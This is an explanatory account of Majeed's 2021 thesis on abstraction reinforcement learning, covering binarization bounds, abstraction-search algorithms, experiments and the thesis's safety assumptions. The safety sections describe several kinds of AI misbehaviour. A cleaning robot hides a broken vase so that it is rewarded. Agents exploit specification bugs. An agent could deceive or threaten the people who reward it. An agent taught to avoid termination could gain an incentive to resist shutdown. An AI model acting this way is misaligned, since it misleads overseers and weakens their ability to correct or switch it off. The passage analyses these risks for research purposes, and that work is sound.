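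Binarization avoids this limit because each state only has to determine the next bit. The abstraction uses the symbol and the bits so far to map each history to a state where 0 is right or to one where 1 is right. The set of states is small because the abstraction does this matching. The bounds limit the number of states, and so the computation needed to plan with the surrogate MDP, but not the complexity of the map from histories to states.

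The newer abstractions are also as circular as ESA, and in the December version the state even includes the optimal action. Majeed and Hutter suggest using the bound as a size limit when searching for a representation, for example when choosing a neural network's architecture. This is reasonable advice about the number of states, but the search may still be very hard.

Binarization also has a drawback in planning. With 16 actions per step, each action takes four bits, so looking ten actions ahead means looking 40 bits ahead. A full search tree has the same number of end points either way, since 16¹⁰ = 2⁴⁰. Majeed and Hutter therefore expect little benefit for methods that plan by tree search. *Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Actuation* (2021) describes the same trade-off between fewer branches and a longer horizon.

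That paper, from September 2021, is also an early example of another use of binarization. It combines the codes with a model of which actions are likely, so that random internal choices produce each real action with the probability the model assigns it. Designers could train the model on general data first and then adapt it to a task. An action's probability is easy to compute as a product over its bits, but there is no efficient way to find the most probable action. Majeed and Hutter's conversion of the discount factor carries over only when the codes contain no information about which actions are likely. The conversion requires every code to have the same length, because otherwise no single λ would discount each action by γ.

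No one appears to have published an improvement on the December 2021 bounds as of late 2026. Majeed and Hutter thought the binarized bound might be the tightest possible for an agent that plans with a surrogate MDP, but they had no matching lower bound to prove it.

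## The 2021 thesis, its position on AI safety, and the later career

Majeed's thesis combines the convergence, homomorphism and binarization results in one framework, abstraction reinforcement learning (ARL), in which an agent faces an arbitrary environment but acts through an abstraction. Majeed's central claim is that ARL is "a pathway to a scalable artificial general intelligence". He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean an agent that does at least as well as people in almost every domain, without anyone redesigning or retraining it for each one.

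Majeed argues that specialised programs are too brittle for this. Theoretical models of general agents, such as AIXI, need far too much computation, he argues, and their policies depend on an ever-growing history. An abstraction could offer a compromise, since a small computer could use a coarse map with few states and a larger computer could use a finer one. Performance would then decline gradually as resources shrink.

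The earlier results prove that suitable maps exist for every environment, but not that an agent can find one. Majeed calls the central claim deliberately open-ended and gives high priority to finding a sound algorithm for learning abstractions.

Besides the adapted papers, the thesis has a catalogue of abstractions, a chapter on how an agent might learn one, and a set of experiments. The catalogue takes familiar ways of grouping states and applies them to histories. One variant groups histories if each action falls short of the best action by the same amount in each history, so a history with Q-values of 5 and 3 could share a state with one whose Q-values are 8 and 6. Majeed defines several such variants but does not develop them.

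### Searching for an abstraction

Chapter 10 builds on Hutter's sketch of a search. The agent holds one candidate map and draws a competitor from a list. It gathers more experience, uses Q-learning to estimate values under both maps, keeps the better map and draws again. Deciding which map is better is difficult because the true Q-values are unknown.

Suppose the ball in the earlier example rolls at a constant speed, and the candidate maps record its last one, two or three positions. Adding a second position splits each state by the ball's direction and speed. This changes the Q-values, so one position is not enough. Adding a third doesn't change them, so the agent should keep the two-position map. In general, the agent should prefer a finer map only if its extra distinctions change the Q-values.

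Often neither map is a finer version of the other. For example, one might record the last two positions, and the other the latest position and the ball's colour. The agent then also runs Q-learning on their product, which records everything that either map records. In this example, the first map's Q-values match the product's and the second's do not, so the agent keeps the first. If neither matches, the agent keeps the smaller map for now and relies on a later candidate to replace it.

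Hutter's version of this rule can compare every pair of maps only if the list also contains their products. Majeed conjectures that the list only needs to contain the best map, meaning the coarsest Q-uniform one. This is plausible because combining the best map with any other adds only distinctions that don't affect the Q-values, so with exact estimates the best map never loses a comparison. But the agent can't be sure it has found the best map until it has ruled out all the others.

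With limited data, the agent has to treat Q-values as equal when they are within some tolerance, so two maps can both match a third without matching each other. If three maps assign an action the values 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8 and the tolerance is 0.5, the second matches both of the others, but the first and third don't match. To deal with this, Majeed sorts the maps into classes one at a time, admitting a map only if it matches every member. The classes then depend on the order in which the agent meets the maps, since the 5.4 map is grouped with whichever of the other two the agent meets first. Majeed's proof that the best map is selected assumes that any finer version of it belongs to the same class, which this sorting does not ensure.

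When two maps disagree, the last rule in the chapter selects the one whose Q-values are closer to those of their product. The rule does not require the best map to be on the list. Majeed conjectures that it ranks all the maps consistently.

Majeed presents these algorithms without guarantees and assumes unlimited data for most of them. Most candidates will not be Q-uniform, so the 2018 convergence theorem does not cover the estimates that the agent compares. Kara and Yüksel's later theorem covers many more maps, but only if the long-run averages settle. They may not settle here, because the agent may change its behaviour whenever it changes its map. The list of candidates could also be enormous, since there are about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to sort just the hundred pairs of ball positions into two states.

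### Weighing accuracy against complexity

The other method in Chapter 10 gives each map a score. It follows the minimum description length principle, which favours the model that gives the shortest description of the data when we count both the model itself and whatever it fails to explain. The agent chooses the map with the lowest value of

mean squared error + α × complexity.

To calculate the error, the agent compares the Q-value it would have predicted at each step of its history with the discounted reward it went on to collect. It leaves out the most recent steps, because too few of the rewards that follow them have arrived. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the map, and α sets the relative weight of error and complexity. In the ball example, remembering a second position needs a slightly longer program but greatly reduces the error. Remembering a third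 lengthens the program for no benefit.

Hutter had used a similar score in 2009 to look for states that form an MDP. That score measured how compactly the agent could encode its sequences of states and rewards. Majeed scores the predicted values instead, because a Q-uniform map need not predict the next state.

No algorithm can always find the length of the shortest program, so a practical version needs a substitute, and Majeed allows any reasonable measure of complexity. The map that gives every history its own state is a more serious problem. Majeed treats it as the most complex map, but a program that copies its input is very short. If the agent replayed its data until the estimates settled, this map would also fit the past rewards perfectly, but it would give the agent no information about new histories. The score would therefore need a further penalty for the number of states, or a test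 on fresh data.

### Experiments with a bolder grouping

Chapter 11 comes from Timothy McMahon's 2019 project at ANU, which Majeed supervised and contributed to equally. It concerns value-uniform abstractions, an earlier idea of Hutter's, which group histories by their best action and its value, to within ε. Leike's counterexample had shown that the resulting policy can fail badly after some histories, so McMahon and Majeed asked whether such failures are rare enough to tolerate.

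A bound of Hutter's gave some reason for hope. Suppose every history in a state is worth 5, and the surrogate MDP recommends an action that is worth nothing after one of them. Under the bound, the action's weighted average can fall short of 5 by at most 3ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.3, so the bad history can have at most 6 per cent of the weight.

Their first conjecture was that within each state, the average loss from following the surrogate's policy, weighted as in the surrogate, is of order ε times some power of 1/(1 − γ). To test this, they generated 1,000 random MDPs for each setting, with 64 states, two actions and at most four possible next states from any state. An MDP drawn entirely at random almost never has states that can be grouped in this way, so they used a method by David Johnston that first draws the values for the small abstract problem and then builds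 a larger MDP around them.

McMahon and Majeed discarded every MDP in which the surrogate gave an optimal policy. In the rest, they measured the correlation between the loss in a state and −log₂ of the probability of being in that state. The correlation would be positive if large losses occurred mainly in rare states. They varied the number of original states grouped into each abstract state and the noise, which controls how much values within a group differ.

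| Setting | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Noise 1 | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| Noise 5 | 0.002 | 0.58 |
| Noise 10 | 0.004 | 0.29 |
| Noise 15 | −0.002 | 0.61 |
| Noise 20 | −0.005 | 0.17 |
| 2 states per group | 0.006 | 0.14 |
| 4 states per group | 0.006 | 0.16 |
| 16 states per group | 0.005 | 0.24 |
| 32 states per group | 0.005 | 0.21 |

(The noise tests used four states per group. For the group-size tests, the text gives the noise as 5 and the table's caption gives it as 1.)

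All the correlations are close to zero. Even the largest, the only one with a p-value below 0.05, accounts for less than 0.01 per cent of the variation. Majeed concludes that the conjecture is probably false. The correlations are weak evidence for this, because an average loss can be small whether or not the losses are larger in rare states.

But the conjecture is false. We can build a counterexample from the earlier pair of histories, where action β is worth 4.99 after the first and nothing after the second, by lowering the value of α after the second from 5 to 4.9. If the agent has mostly tried α after the second history and β after the first, the averages are about 4.9 for α and 4.99 for β, so an agent that follows the surrogate chooses β. If we then add an earlier state that always leads to the second history, the agent loses 0.9 × 4.9, or about 4.4, every time it starts there, so the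 average loss in that state is also about 4.4. We can make ε as small as we like without reducing this loss much.

The second conjecture averages the loss over all states, weighting each by how often the agent visits it while following the surrogate's policy. In most of another 1,000 MDPs with noise 1, the average loss was above 10. Majeed accepts that this does not refute the conjecture, because values within a group could differ by 2 and the bound could be in the hundreds. The case against it depends on a further run with zero noise, in which the values within each group agreed exactly and Majeed still saw no sign of a bound.

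That result conflicts with a theorem of Hutter's quoted at the start of the chapter. If the values agree exactly, the surrogate's policy is optimal and there should be no loss. The cause may be a numerical error, or McMahon and Majeed may have disturbed the values by adding a small constant to the transition probabilities to keep every state reachable.

The second conjecture is true as Majeed states it, with weights that match the policy's own visits. An argument like Hutter's for ESA shows that the surrogate's state values are off by at most ε/(1 − γ). Taking the surrogate's action therefore loses at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ) per decision, averaged over the histories in the state. Because the weights match the agent's visits, the same bound holds for its average loss per decision over time. Adding up the discounted losses gives an average total loss of at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ)², or 190ε when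 γ = 0.9.

The experiments did not test this claim, because their surrogate used different weights, based on how often an agent would visit each state if it always repeated the same action. Majeed's conclusion that value-uniform grouping is unlikely to be useful is therefore too strong. Still, the bound is hard to exploit, because the policy and the weights depend on each other and an agent may never find a consistent pair.

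The random search behind Majeed's conjecture about near-optimal actions used the same set-up, except that the states also recorded those actions. Every surrogate led to an optimal policy. The test was small and used only two actions, but the later proof by Majeed and Hutter confirmed what it suggested.

Majeed's Python framework, PyARL, dates from 2018. Majeed also contributed numerical analysis to James Parker's 2019 ANU project on looping context trees, a possible class of models for general agents.

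### What the thesis assumes about safety

In the opening chapter, Majeed lists four milestones and calls each one essential for an AGI that is realizable, beneficial and safe:

- Scalability means that the agent makes good use of whatever computing resources it has, and that its performance declines gracefully when they are scarce.
- Specification means that people can tell the agent what they want.
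- Robustness means that the agent can cope with small disturbances.
- Assurance means that people can monitor and control the agent, which matters most when it can affect the world in unintended ways.

The thesis covers only scalability. Majeed sets specification aside by adopting the reward hypothesis, the assumption that every task has a reward signal that leads to the intended behaviour when the agent maximises it. Majeed thinks this assumption is easy to satisfy in most domains because people can usually recognise success. For example, they can reward a robot if the dinner is cooked and the kitchen is clean.

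The assumption excludes cases where people reward the wrong thing. In Majeed's example of a robot that cleans a room, the robot should get no reward if it has damaged something or cheated, but the person giving the reward has to notice. If the robot hides a broken vase, the room looks properly cleaned, so the person rewards the robot and it learns to hide damage. Majeed recognises the general problem in the final chapter, where he mentions agents that exploit a bug in the specification to collect the same reward repeatedly.

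Majeed relies for assurance on a clean separation between agent and environment. The agent affects the world only through a fixed set of actions, and neither side can observe the other's internal workings. This separation excludes an agent that rewrites its own program, and an environment that damages the agent's memory or copies its code. A real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world, so neither can be ruled out.

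The separation also provides less assurance than Majeed suggests. A fixed set of actions can have unlimited effects, as with a program whose only action is to send a message over the internet. The people who give the rewards are part of the environment, so the agent could deceive or threaten them without crossing the boundary. Abstraction may even make monitoring harder, because a Q-uniform map can ignore any difference that does not affect future reward. If the broken vase does not affect the robot's future reward, histories in which the vase is broken can share a state with histories in which it is intact, and a supervisor who looks only at the states cannot tell them apart.

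Majeed treats robustness as covered because the main results allow an error tolerance ε. That tolerance covers small differences between the values of histories in the same state, but not every small change in the world. For example, a machine that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 10 when γ = 0.9. Adding a 1 per cent chance of permanent breakdown at each step lowers its value to about 9.17. That drop is more than 1,600 times the tolerance of 0.0005 that ESA needs to keep the loss within 0.1. The framework does allow environments that change over time, so an abstraction can account for breakdowns if it is Q-uniform for the environment that includes them, but an abstraction chosen for the environment without breakdowns has no such guarantee.

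Majeed does not claim that the assumptions are realistic, and he calls relaxing them an important direction for future research. The assumptions are reasonable for a thesis about the number of states. The theorems hold for any bounded reward, including one that does not represent what people want. A good abstraction would therefore help an agent maximise a badly chosen reward too, so the theorems are not evidence that an ARL agent would be safe.

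### Mortal agents and other proposals

In the last chapter of the thesis, Majeed returns to safety and proposes "mortal" agents. The thesis assumes throughout that the agent interacts with its environment forever. If someone switches the agent off for repairs and later restarts it, the agent experiences only a jump in its observations. Majeed compares this to a person waking from a coma, who can work out that some time is missing. An agent that has experienced only such gaps has no basis for expecting a permanent end, and so may do nothing to avoid a catastrophe. People could punish it with a very low reward after each narrow escape, but this could be an inefficient way to teach it.

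Majeed suggests adding a termination signal. Once it appears, the environment repeats it forever, whatever the agent does. To plan around it, the agent would need either a strong enough prior belief that termination is possible or some memory of similar situations. An abstraction could then help it explore safely by separating safe states from unsafe ones. Majeed leaves the formal theory to future work and refers readers to a 2016 paper by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter on death in universal AI.

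The theory would need new foundations, because the 2018 convergence theorem assumes that the agent can always return to every state. It would also have to cover deliberate shutdown, since Majeed includes decommissioning among his examples of how an interaction can end. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.5 per step, which is worth 5 in total when γ = 0.9. It has a reason to resist being switched off if termination gives no reward, and a reason to seek termination if that gives 1 per step forever, which is worth 10. It would be indifferent only if termination were worth the same as continuing. Teaching an agent to avoid death could therefore conflict with the control that Majeed calls essential under assurance.

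The other proposals concern scale and ease of use. Majeed suggests a "no reward" signal, distinct from a reward of zero, when the designers cannot say how well the agent is doing. The agent would then use its own estimate. A hierarchy of abstractions could link fine control, such as muscle movements, to broad tasks, such as surgery. An agent that only had to become near-optimal eventually, or on average, might need fewer states than one that has to be near-optimal after every history.

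The December 2021 preprint still gives ANU as Majeed's address, and the public record consulted does not show a later post, talk or publication.
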